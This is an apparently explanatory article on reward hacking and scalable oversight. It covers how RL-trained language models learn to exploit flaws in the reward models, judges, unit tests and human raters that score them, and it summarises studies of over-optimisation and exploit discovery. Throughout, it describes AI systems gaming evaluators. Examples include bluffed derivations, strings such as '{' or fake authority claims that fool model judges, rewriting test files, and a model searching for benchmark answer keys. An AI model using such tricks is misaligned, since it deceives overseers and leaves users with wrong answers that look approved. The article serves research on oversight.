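# How language models learn to exploit the evaluators that judge them, and what this means for scalable oversight

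## Evaluators in training and what it means to exploit one

Developers train large language models partly by scoring their answers and using an algorithm to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The *evaluator* is whatever decides the score, such as a paid human rater, a second language model, or a suite of software tests. This training makes the model better at producing answers its evaluator scores highly, which usually means better answers. But if the evaluator keeps making the same mistake, training can push the model towards exploiting that mistake, so that its wrong answers become more convincing while its answers overall become no more correct. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a central obstacle to scalable oversight, the search for ways for people to reliably supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

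An early case involved a simulated robot hand. In 2017 researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind were testing a way to teach a task without a written formula for success. A person watched two short clips of the robot and picked the one closer to the goal. Software fitted a scoring function to the person's choices, the robot practised to raise its score, and the person then compared more clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated body that learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took one person less than an hour. The research paper on the method, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), reports that people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the system did.

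Grasping went less well. The robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it appeared to be holding the object when it wasn't. The raters had acted in good faith and the learning algorithm had worked as intended, but the flat image gave too little sense of depth, so a hand in front of an object could earn the same approval as a hand around it. OpenAI changed the evaluation rather than the robot, adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters estimate depth.

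### From a score to a changed model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its parameters determine how probable each next token is. The model in training goes by the name of *policy*. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, boils the update down to one line:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ is the model's parameters, s is the prompt, a is the answer, and πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives that answer. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make the answer more likely. Ψ is a number that depends on the evaluator's score. The update makes the answer more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Correctness affects the update only through Ψ. Because the score for a language model normally covers the whole answer, a sound opening, a bluff in the middle and a lucky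 last line can all receive the same weight.

RLHF, RLAIF and RLVR differ in where the score comes from. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), raters compare pairs of answers, developers train a separate *reward model* to predict the raters' choices, and the policy trains against the reward model's scores. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) replaces the human raters with a language model. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) is for tasks where software can check the result. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, replaced the reward model with a function that returns pass or fail, for instance by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known one.

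Other names describe what happens to the score afterwards. In group-based reinforcement learning, best known through GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the policy writes several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, as *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Suppose the evaluator accepts two of eight answers, scoring them 1 and the rest 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each accepted answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. An accepted answer gets +1.73 even if it is wrong. If the evaluator accepts all eight answers or none, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

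DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy directly on stored pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. In its basic form, the evaluator judges every pair before training starts, so any mistakes it makes are already in the labels. In best-of-N, the policy writes N answers and the user receives the one with the highest score, with no change to the policy's parameters. Rejection sampling selects answers in a similar way, but developers then train the model on them.

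RLHF usually penalises the policy for moving away from the model it started as. The algorithm maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that model's. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one lets it optimise reward more freely. Lambert's reason for the penalty is that the reward is at best a proxy for the real objective, and a policy that optimises it too hard stops serving that objective well.

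### What can serve as an evaluator

A *judge* is a language model used as an evaluator. It makes a large difference whether the judge has a correct answer to refer to.

| Evaluator | How it reaches a verdict | How a wrong answer gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater | Reads or watches the output, often under a time limit | The error is subtle, or the answer sounds assured |
| Learned reward model | Computes a number from patterns in past human choices | The answer has features that raters liked, or is unlike anything in the training data |
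| Judge with a reference answer | Compares the output with a correct answer | The judge mistakes a different answer for an equivalent one, or the reference is wrong |
| Reference-free judge | Reads only the question and the proposed answer | The judge cannot solve the problem and goes along with the argument it reads |
| Rubric | A rater or judge works through a written list of criteria | The answer meets every listed point and fails on something the list omits |
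| Unit tests | Software runs the submitted program on chosen inputs | The program fails only on inputs that the tests leave out |
| Proof checker | Software such as Lean verifies each step of a formal proof | The formal statement differs from the question people meant to ask |

Automatic checks make errors, although the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) credits them with removing the subjectivity of human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that these checks reject some correct answers and accept some incorrect ones, and it builds corrections for both errors into the training algorithm.

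### Three rewards, and the gaps between them

The word "reward" can refer to several things, and these can disagree. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes true correctness, the human verdict and the training proxy. True correctness is what the developer wants. Establishing it typically takes several experts with no time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training. The human verdict comes from an individual rater in a hurry. The training proxy is the cheap automatic score that the algorithm optimizes, such as the output of a reward model.

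Human verdicts differ from true correctness whenever raters take shortcuts. Raters overlook small errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The robot hand is an example of this difference between verdict and correctness.

The proxy can also disagree with human judgment. Wen and colleagues cite a 2017 summarisation model trained on ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. The model learned to write summaries that scored well but were barely readable. That kind of failure is annoying but fairly safe, because anyone who reads the output can see that it is bad and discard it.

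RLVR doesn't require human verdicts, and the gap is directly between the proxy and true correctness. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a checker that looks only at final results gives a correct guess with invented reasoning the same mark as an honest derivation.

The worrying case is the one where the errors line up. If raters are susceptible to rhetoric, a reward model that imitates them will probably score rhetoric highly too. A policy that becomes more rhetorical then gains on the proxy and with human raters at once, while true correctness stands still, and looking at the output no longer reveals the problem. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment with real raters. (Even "true correctness" is a stand-in in such experiments. For their programming task it meant passing a full set of unit tests, 34 per problem on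 average.)

### What counts as reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists reward hacking as one of five practical research problems and illustrates it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it is rewarded for how much bleach it uses, which is ordinarily a fair sign of cleaning, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

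*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition. A proxy is *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts the attic and bedroom at 1 each and the kitchen at 0, it is incomplete but not hackable, because no change of plan that raises it leaves the owner worse off. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the value to the owner from 2 to 1.

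Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, every proxy is hackable except in trivial cases, where the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. Safe proxies do exist when the set of possible policies is finite, as with the three rooms. The theorem shows that a harmful improvement exists, but not that training will find it, which is why they call their definition conservative.

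*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by its outcome. It occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. This definition is easier to apply, but it excludes an important case for language models, in which approval rises while correctness stays flat. Wen and colleagues count that case as reward hacking. Their wider usage is more helpful here, so "reward hacking" will mean gaining reward through flaws in the evaluation rather than by doing the intended task.

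Reward hacking can involve fooling the evaluator, which means leaving it untouched but giving it something it misjudges, as when a faulty program passes weak tests. It can also involve tampering, which means interfering with the machinery that produces the score, as when an agent rewrites the test file. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and acknowledge that the border is imprecise. The robot hand, for example, is hard to classify. Wang and colleagues list camera-angle tricks alongside test rewriting, on the grounds that both exploit the channel through which oversight works. But the hand changed neither the camera nor the raters' procedure, so fooling seems the better description.

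Some behavior fits neither term well. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing and searched for the answer key online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones. A model that copies from the key gives a correct answer and leaves the key unaltered, but it has not done the task.

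Exploitation differs from ordinary error. An evaluator with a fixed flaw will misjudge some answers from any model, including one that has never trained against it, and the errors Cai and colleagues describe can be of this ordinary kind. Exploitation begins when training or selection shifts the policy's output towards the answers that trigger the flaw. A bug in a grading script that has little effect in the first week of training may therefore be the main source of reward in the fourth.

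A model can exploit an evaluator without intending to deceive it. Best-of-N is the clearest case because the model does not learn anything. If one of the N answers is wrong in a way that the evaluator overrates, picking the top score tends to pick that answer. In Rogero's account, early reinforcement learning systems found their exploits more or less by accident, and training reinforced the exploits because they scored well. More recently, OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" persona, and it happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The policy learned to mention them more, OpenAI trained further models on its outputs, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning goblins unusually often, which nobody had planned.

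A model may also exploit an evaluator intentionally. Rogero collects cases from 2026 in which models openly discuss, in their written reasoning, how to get past the grader. Such reasoning may make an exploit more elaborate, but the pressure to exploit the grader comes from the score.

### Why a weaker overseer makes it worse

Scalable oversight began as a response to the problem that careful evaluation takes too long to do at every step. Amodei and colleagues asked how to train a cleaning robot when the ideal signal is the user's opinion after a few hours of close inspection, but the practical signal at each step is whether any dirt is visible. They suggested combining occasional thorough inspections with frequent quick checks. A robot that swept the mess under the rug would then do well on the quick checks but badly on the inspections, and training could correct it. This approach assumes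 that somebody can carry out the thorough inspections.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that the overseer is more capable than the model. It defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills the task requires. An overseer who is stronger than the model can check a sample of accepted answers, find the bad ones and estimate how often the evaluator is wrong. A weaker overseer may accept the same bad answers again, and more time will not help much if the overseer lacks the necessary knowledge. When approval rises, this overseer has no independent way to tell whether the model has improved or only become more persuasive.

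To study this while experts can still check the results, Bowman and colleagues used *sandwiching*, an idea from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The experimenters choose a task at which the model is better than the human participants but worse than experts. The participants must get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts mark the results only at the end. In the trial version, existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group of participants answered 100 specialist exam questions. Another answered 100 questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words each, under a five-minute limit that was too short to read a whole story. Both groups worked with an unreliable chat assistant. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

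That result is encouraging, but the trial was small. Each task had five participants, and the published results exclude one per task because that person did better unaided than the model did. More importantly, the assistant stayed fixed rather than being trained on the participants' verdicts, so it had no chance to adapt to their mistakes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens when an assistant has that chance.

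This problem already exists in programming, where Rogero reports that reward hacking becomes more common as coding agents outgrow the checks on their work. Methods for overseeing a model with a weaker overseer have made progress in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such a protocol in production.

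## How optimisation finds an evaluator's errors

An evaluator can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Its false-positive rate, F, is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate, M, is the share of right answers it rejects. If a share A of the policy's answers are correct, the share of all answers that the evaluator accepts is

A(1 − M) + (1 − A)F

Subtracting A gives the judge–truth gap, which is the share of answers accepted minus the share that are correct:

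gap = (1 − A)F − AM

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derives this identity and, from it, an upper bound on the gap. Since F is at most 1 and AM is at least 0, an evaluator can overstate a policy's accuracy by at most 1 − A, the share of answers the policy gets wrong.

Suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 right, and the evaluator rejects 10 per cent of right answers and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones. It accepts 180 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so 69 per cent of the accepted answers are right, and the evaluator usefully filters a weak policy. Now suppose training changes the wrong answers until the evaluator accepts 90 per cent of them, while the policy still gets 200 questions right. The evaluator then accepts 180 right answers and 720 wrong ones. A developer who watches only the acceptance rate sees it rise from 26 to 90 per cent. But only 20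 per cent of the accepted answers are right, the same as among all the answers, so acceptance is no longer evidence of correctness.

The same change does much less damage to a policy that is usually right, as the lower half of this table shows. M is 0.1 in every row.

| Policy | Correct (A) | F | Accepted | Right among accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, before training | 20% | 0.1 | 26% | 69% | 6 points |
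| Weak, after training | 20% | 0.9 | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| Strong, before training | 90% | 0.1 | 82% | 99% | −8 points |
| Strong, after training | 90% | 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

The gap can come close to its ceiling in practice. When Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts, the gap reached 0.735, against a ceiling of 0.791. A small gap is weaker evidence of an accurate evaluator than it seems, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. If half the answers are right and F and M are both 0.3, the evaluator accepts exactly half the answers and the gap is zero, but 30 per cent of the answers it accepts are wrong.

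### Why F can rise when the evaluator stays the same

F can rise from 0.1 to 0.9 without any change to the evaluator, because F is an average over the wrong answers that a particular policy writes, and training changes those answers. Suppose some wrong answers are plain mistakes, which the evaluator accepts 5 per cent of the time, and the rest are bluffs, which give a false derivation confidently and which it accepts 95 per cent of the time. F then rises from 0.1 to 0.9 if training increases the share of bluffs among wrong answers from one in eighteen to seventeen in eighteen.

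Training pushes the policy towards bluffing because the evaluator accepts 95 per cent of bluffs and only 90 per cent of correct answers. A policy that always bluffed would outscore one that always solved the problem. Bluffing is also easier to learn when the problems are beyond the policy's ability. A developer who tested this evaluator on the starting policy's answers would find that it accepted 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 10 per cent of correct ones, which would not reveal the problem.

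### What happens when the evaluator picks the best of many answers

Best-of-N isolates the effect of selection because it doesn't change the policy's parameters. Before training, the evaluator accepts 26 per cent of the weak policy's answers. If the policy writes ten answers to each question and the evaluator's verdicts on them are independent, the evaluator accepts at least one 95 per cent of the time. The user then gets a right answer about 66 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent, so a fallible evaluator can help a lot here. Writing more answers raises that rate towards a limit of 69 per cent, because a pass/fail evaluator cannot rank the answers it accepts.

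That calculation treats all questions as equally hard. On a question the policy never gets right, every accepted answer is a mistake by the evaluator. With F at 0.1, the evaluator accepts at least one of ten wrong answers 65 per cent of the time, and at least one of fifty wrong answers 99.5 per cent of the time. Extra sampling on such a question only raises the chance that the user receives a wrong answer that the evaluator has approved.

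Most reward models give a graded score, so selection can keep pushing towards the very top of the scale. Researchers measure how far it has moved the output by the KL divergence from the original policy. For best-of-N there is a formula, which follows from the ranks of the answers. Let u be the share of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. That answer wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability u^(N−1), and any of the N draws could have produced it. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by N·u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning answers gives

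KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 1.4 nats for ten samples, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. It is exact if no two answers ever tie, and otherwise it is an upper bound. For example, if a policy always writes the same answer, picking the best of a thousand copies changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero rather than 5.9 nats.

Whether all this selection does harm depends on the errors in the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first work through a benign case, in which the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. If the noise averages zero, the expected quality of an answer with a given score is

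mean quality + (score − mean quality) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and noise vary equally, half of any apparent improvement is real. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the highest-scoring of a hundred answers is about 3.5 points above the mean in score and about 1.8 points above it in true quality. True quality still goes up with every increase in the number of answers.

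### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues needed too many measurements to afford human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell.

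Two simple curves fit the gold reward R well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence,

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how much is gained at the start, and β sets how quickly the gains wear off. In the best-of-N curve, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β it has fallen back to its starting value. The researchers chose this curve from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt and then tested it with up to 60,000, so at least the best-of-N result was a prediction.

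Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to optimisation leading the policy to produce outputs of a kind the proxy was not trained on. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain such a fall. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy may also give an absurdly long answer a high score. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which fits this explanation, and more preference data also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more.

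The experiments give little evidence that a KL penalty stops a policy from exploiting the evaluator's errors. In the reinforcement learning runs, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty, so the penalty acted much like stopping early. The researchers caution that other training settings might change this. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to get the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe under one method may not be safe under the other.

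The experiments in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" cannot capture the mistakes people make when they label answers, because the gold reward is itself a model's output. The paper acknowledges this large omission, and its example of such a mistake is the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The paper also judges its models too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warns that its curves might break down for models that can.

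*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the curve found for reinforcement learning to DPO-style methods, which have no separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. The curve's error is half that of a simple quadratic fit. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

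Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a developer can push for a given amount of preference data. Write C for the number of comparisons and K for the KL divergence the developer allows. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log C, K)

so whichever of log C and K is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds log C, the policy can move further but the data contain no more information about which direction is better. A developer who wants to double the useful KL budget has to square the number of comparisons, more or less.

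Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples. As they raised the amount of data, C, from 600 to 300,000, peak gold reward closely followed √log C, which rises by only about 40 per cent over that 500-fold increase. A straight line or √C fitted far worse. With the smallest proxy, √log C fitted barely better than log C, explaining 99.2 per cent of the variation compared with 99.0 per cent, so the evidence for strongly diminishing returns is better than the evidence for that exact formula.

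### When rare errors are enormous

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what a KL penalty can guarantee in principle. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.) The paper treats the reward model's score as true value plus error, and shows that what the penalty can guarantee depends on how quickly the probability of very large errors shrinks. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

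Suppose the chance that an evaluator overrates an answer by more than t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. If a policy wrote answers overrated by more than 1,000 one time in a hundred and otherwise behaved as before, its average score would rise by about 10 or more, while its KL divergence from the original policy would be only 0.15 nats. If it instead wrote answers overrated by more than 100,000 one time in ten thousand, the gain would be at least as large and the divergence would be only about 0.002 nats. If the chance were e^(−t), which is light-tailed, either change would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

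When errors are heavy-tailed, there are policies that score arbitrarily high and diverge almost nowhere from the starting model, yet are no better than it in true value, so a penalty on divergence cannot rule them out. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues point out that the heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies exist, but not whether training would reach them. The same is true of the theorem of Skalse and colleagues on hackable proxies.

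In tests of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one of the three samples was ambiguous. The tests also included a search for strings of tokens with extremely high scores. A model that produced the best of these strings 1 per cent of the time would have diverged from the original model by more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so stronger methods might still find worse exploits.

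If reward models have light-tailed errors, the fall in gold reward in the experiments of Gao and colleagues needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value are not independent, and they construct an example to show how this could cause the fall. In the example, a reward model scores excellent answers exactly right but overrates some middling answers and underrates others by the same amount. Its scores are right on average at every level of quality, but the highest scores go to middling answers that it greatly overrates, so strong selection for high scores yields middling answers. They consider this a likely explanation but leave open the possibility that the errors of OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails.

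A pass/fail evaluator avoids the problem of heavy-tailed errors because no answer can score more than 1. It can still overstate a policy's accuracy, A, by as much as 1 − A, which is most of the scale when the policy is weak.

### Random errors and systematic ones

Training can tolerate many evaluator errors if they are random. If the evaluator rejects a fraction M of right answers and accepts a fraction F of wrong ones, a right answer earns an average reward of 1 − M and a wrong answer earns F. The difference, 1 − M − F, is 0.8 when both error rates are 10 per cent and 0.4 when both are 30 per cent. Random errors make the reward signal weaker and noisier, but right answers still earn more on average as long as M + F is less than 1.

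Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on short Python problems. They trained Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, using unit tests as the reward, and deliberately corrupted the results. In the main experiment, each time the policy wrote a group of answers to a problem, there was a fixed probability p that they would flip all the group's test results, turning passes into failures and failures into passes. They then measured the trained models with the uncorrupted tests.

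At noise rates up to 20 per cent, the average score late in training was within 1 percentage point of the 89 per cent reached without noise. At 30 per cent noise, the score was about 2 points lower, and from 40 per cent it dropped substantially. These results need some caution because there were only 90 validation problems, and at 20 per cent noise the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

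The algebra explains why this kind of noise is so mild. Because group-based reinforcement learning weights each answer against the rest of its group, flipping the whole group reverses the sign of every weight and leaves the sizes alone. On average the policy therefore receives the correct weights multiplied by (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. At 20 per cent noise this is 0.6, so the update is weaker but still points the right way. (The calculation leaves aside a separate penalty for badly formatted answers and a limit on the size of each update.)

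Flipping the results of individual answers scrambles the comparison within a group, and seems to do more harm than flipping the whole group's results together. At 10 per cent noise, the best score was 89.1 per cent with whole-group flips and 86.4 per cent when each answer could flip independently. The lower figure rests on only two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Random errors are harmless because they don't repeat. If the evaluator accepts a bad program today by chance, it will probably reject a similar one tomorrow, so the policy has nothing to learn. In the bluffing example the errors do repeat. The evaluator consistently accepts 95 per cent of bluffs, compared with 90 per cent of correct answers, even though its F and M are only 0.1 and the average calculation suggests it should train the policy well. A low average error rate is no protection if the evaluator accepts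 one kind of wrong answer more often than right ones and the policy can produce that kind.

Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial noise does not model persistent blind spots, but they also tried replacing the unit tests with judges that read the program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the policy peaked at 87.1 per cent, close to the 90 per cent peak with real tests. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, it peaked early at 70.4 per cent and then got worse while the judge's scores kept rising. This looks like exploitation of a systematic error, but each judge had only one run, and the researchers compared the judge's scores on training problems with real results on validation problems, so the experiment cannot establish what the policy was exploiting.

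### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Real judges have several flaws at once. A policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes writes answers that trigger it, because training cannot reinforce an answer that the policy never writes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicts that the policy will first exploit the pattern with the highest *exposure*. A pattern's exposure is the rate at which the starting policy produces it (its propensity) multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it (its false-positive rate).

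The judges saw the correct answer to a maths problem and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. Some still often accepted a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", or a bare assertion that the answer is correct. The researchers picked 14 such patterns and tested the judges with a typical example of each on 471 problems. R1-Distill-Verifier accepted "{" on 63 per cent of problems, while xVerify accepted no pattern on more than 0.4 per cent.

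Propensity was harder to study because the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced the patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 answers matched any of them. So before reinforcement learning, the researchers made three starting policies by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 examples, mostly its own correct answers, with the patterns mixed in. Each pattern made up 0.3 per cent of the examples for one policy, 1.2 per cent for another and 4 per cent for the third. They then sampled each policy 4,000 times on hard problems and 4,000 times on easy ones to measure how often it produced each pattern.

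Each training step used 256 answers, so multiplying exposure by 256 gives the expected number of accepted exploits per step at the start of training. For example, one starting policy opened 2.13 per cent of its answers with a claim of authority ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms..."), and the judge accepted 61 per cent of these. That gives 0.0213 × 0.61 × 256, or about 3.3 accepted exploits per step.

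The 36 main training runs used GRPO and seven judges. Four judges each had three runs on hard problems and three on easy ones. The other three judges, held out to test whether the method would transfer, each had three runs on hard problems. The last three runs were controls with no patterns mixed in. Each run lasted 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. A separate checker, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were correct. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that type had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

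In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, measured in accepted exploits per step. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in only 2. Exposure also predicted the timing reasonably well; patterns with twice the exposure were exploited in about half as many steps. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off.

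A verifier's accuracy on normal answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate on the policy's normal answers than the model it was built from (97.9 per cent compared with 93.3 per cent), but it accepted more of the patterns. On hard problems, the policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs and the original model in one of three.

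In six further runs, the researchers mixed in only two patterns at a time, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher false-positive rate. One run for each pair appears below, and the same pattern won in the second run.

| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Accepted per step | Exploited first? |
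|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes, at step 60 |
| Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes, at step 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes, at step 60 |
| Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

Optimisation favoured the claim about theorems when it was more common but not when it was rare, although the same judge accepted it equally often both times. This is good evidence that the danger of a judge's flaw also depends on the policy.

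One would expect the pattern with the most early reward to win, and false-positive rate alone predicted the winner poorly partly because the researchers set the doses without regard to it. In ordinary training, dose and false-positive rate might be correlated. False-positive rate alone was still nearly as good as exposure at separating the patterns that were ever exploited from those that weren't. It ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 93.7 per cent of the time, against 97.4 per cent for exposure.

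The larger doubt arises because the researchers planted the exploits, which made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. The control runs, which had no planted exploits, showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The study therefore provides good evidence about which available exploit becomes dominant, but very little about how a policy comes up with a new one. The policy was also small, the problems all had whole-number answers, and the 12 runs came from only three starting policies. The exploits were crude strings that any human reader would spot at once. Subtly wrong proofs are harder to list in advance, so their exposure would be much harder to measure.

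### Why hard prompts make exploitation likelier

All 12 cases of exploitation were on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved about 17 per cent of the time, rather than easy ones, which it solved about 76 per cent of the time. Lyu and colleagues also paired hard and easy runs that had the same judge and starting policy. In 7 of the 12 pairs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems. The two sets also differed somewhat in where their problems came from, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

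The judges were not more lenient on hard problems. They accepted 14.7 per cent of the exploits in both sets. What differed was how much each accepted exploit changed the policy. Under GRPO's group weighting, if the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, the weight of an accepted answer is

√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

An answer that is the only one accepted gets a weight of 2.47. With four accepted it gets 0.94, and with seven accepted it gets 0.35. (Two accepted gives 1.62 and not the 1.73 of the earlier example, because this version divides by seven instead of eight when it works out the standard deviation.)

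Early in training, the judges accepted 19 to 23 per cent of answers on hard problems, which gave an accepted exploit a weight of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61 to 67 per cent, which gave it a weight of 0.7 to 0.8. Each accepted exploit therefore pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones.

Rejections also affect training, and they can make a pattern rarer. A pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the group as a whole. If the judge accepts a pattern 40 per cent of the time, training favours it on hard problems, where the average acceptance rate is about 21 per cent. On easy problems, where the average is about 64 per cent, the policy does better by attempting the problem, so training makes the pattern rarer. This may be why some patterns on easy problems did not spread despite exposures as high as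 9.4. It also suggests that the danger is greatest at the edge of a policy's ability, where honest work seldom earns a reward.

The same comparison with the group average explains why a second exploit sometimes replaced the first. In one run, the policy discovered "{" by step 40. The judge accepted "{" 69 per cent of the time, so as "{" filled the groups, the average acceptance rate rose from about 21 per cent towards 69, and "{" lost its advantage over the other responses. Honest attempts at hard problems were now well below average, and training would have made them even rarer. "Thought process:", which the judge accepted 86 per cent of the time, was above average. The policy was exploiting it as well by step 50, and by step 300 it had replaced "{".

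Later exploits appeared in six runs, including the two-pattern runs and some in which the researchers blocked a pattern by rule. Each time, the later exploit had a higher false-positive rate than the first pattern. Exposure on the starting policy did little to predict these exploits. For "Thought process:", it was only about 1.5 in one run. However, a pattern with a higher false-positive rate could not take over if the policy had stopped writing it. In one of the two-pattern runs, the claim about theorems had disappeared from the policy's answers by the time it would have had the advantage, and the claim of authority stayed dominant to the end.

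## Human evaluators

An answer consisting only of "{" may fool a model judge but not a person. Testing whether training can also produce errors that people miss requires human raters. Wen and colleagues used 45 raters, for about 150 hours in total, to compare answers from the same models before and after RLHF.

### An experiment with paid raters

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept only the correct option and the most popular wrong one, and the policy had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic problems, and the policy had to write a Python program. Both policies had 7 billion parameters.

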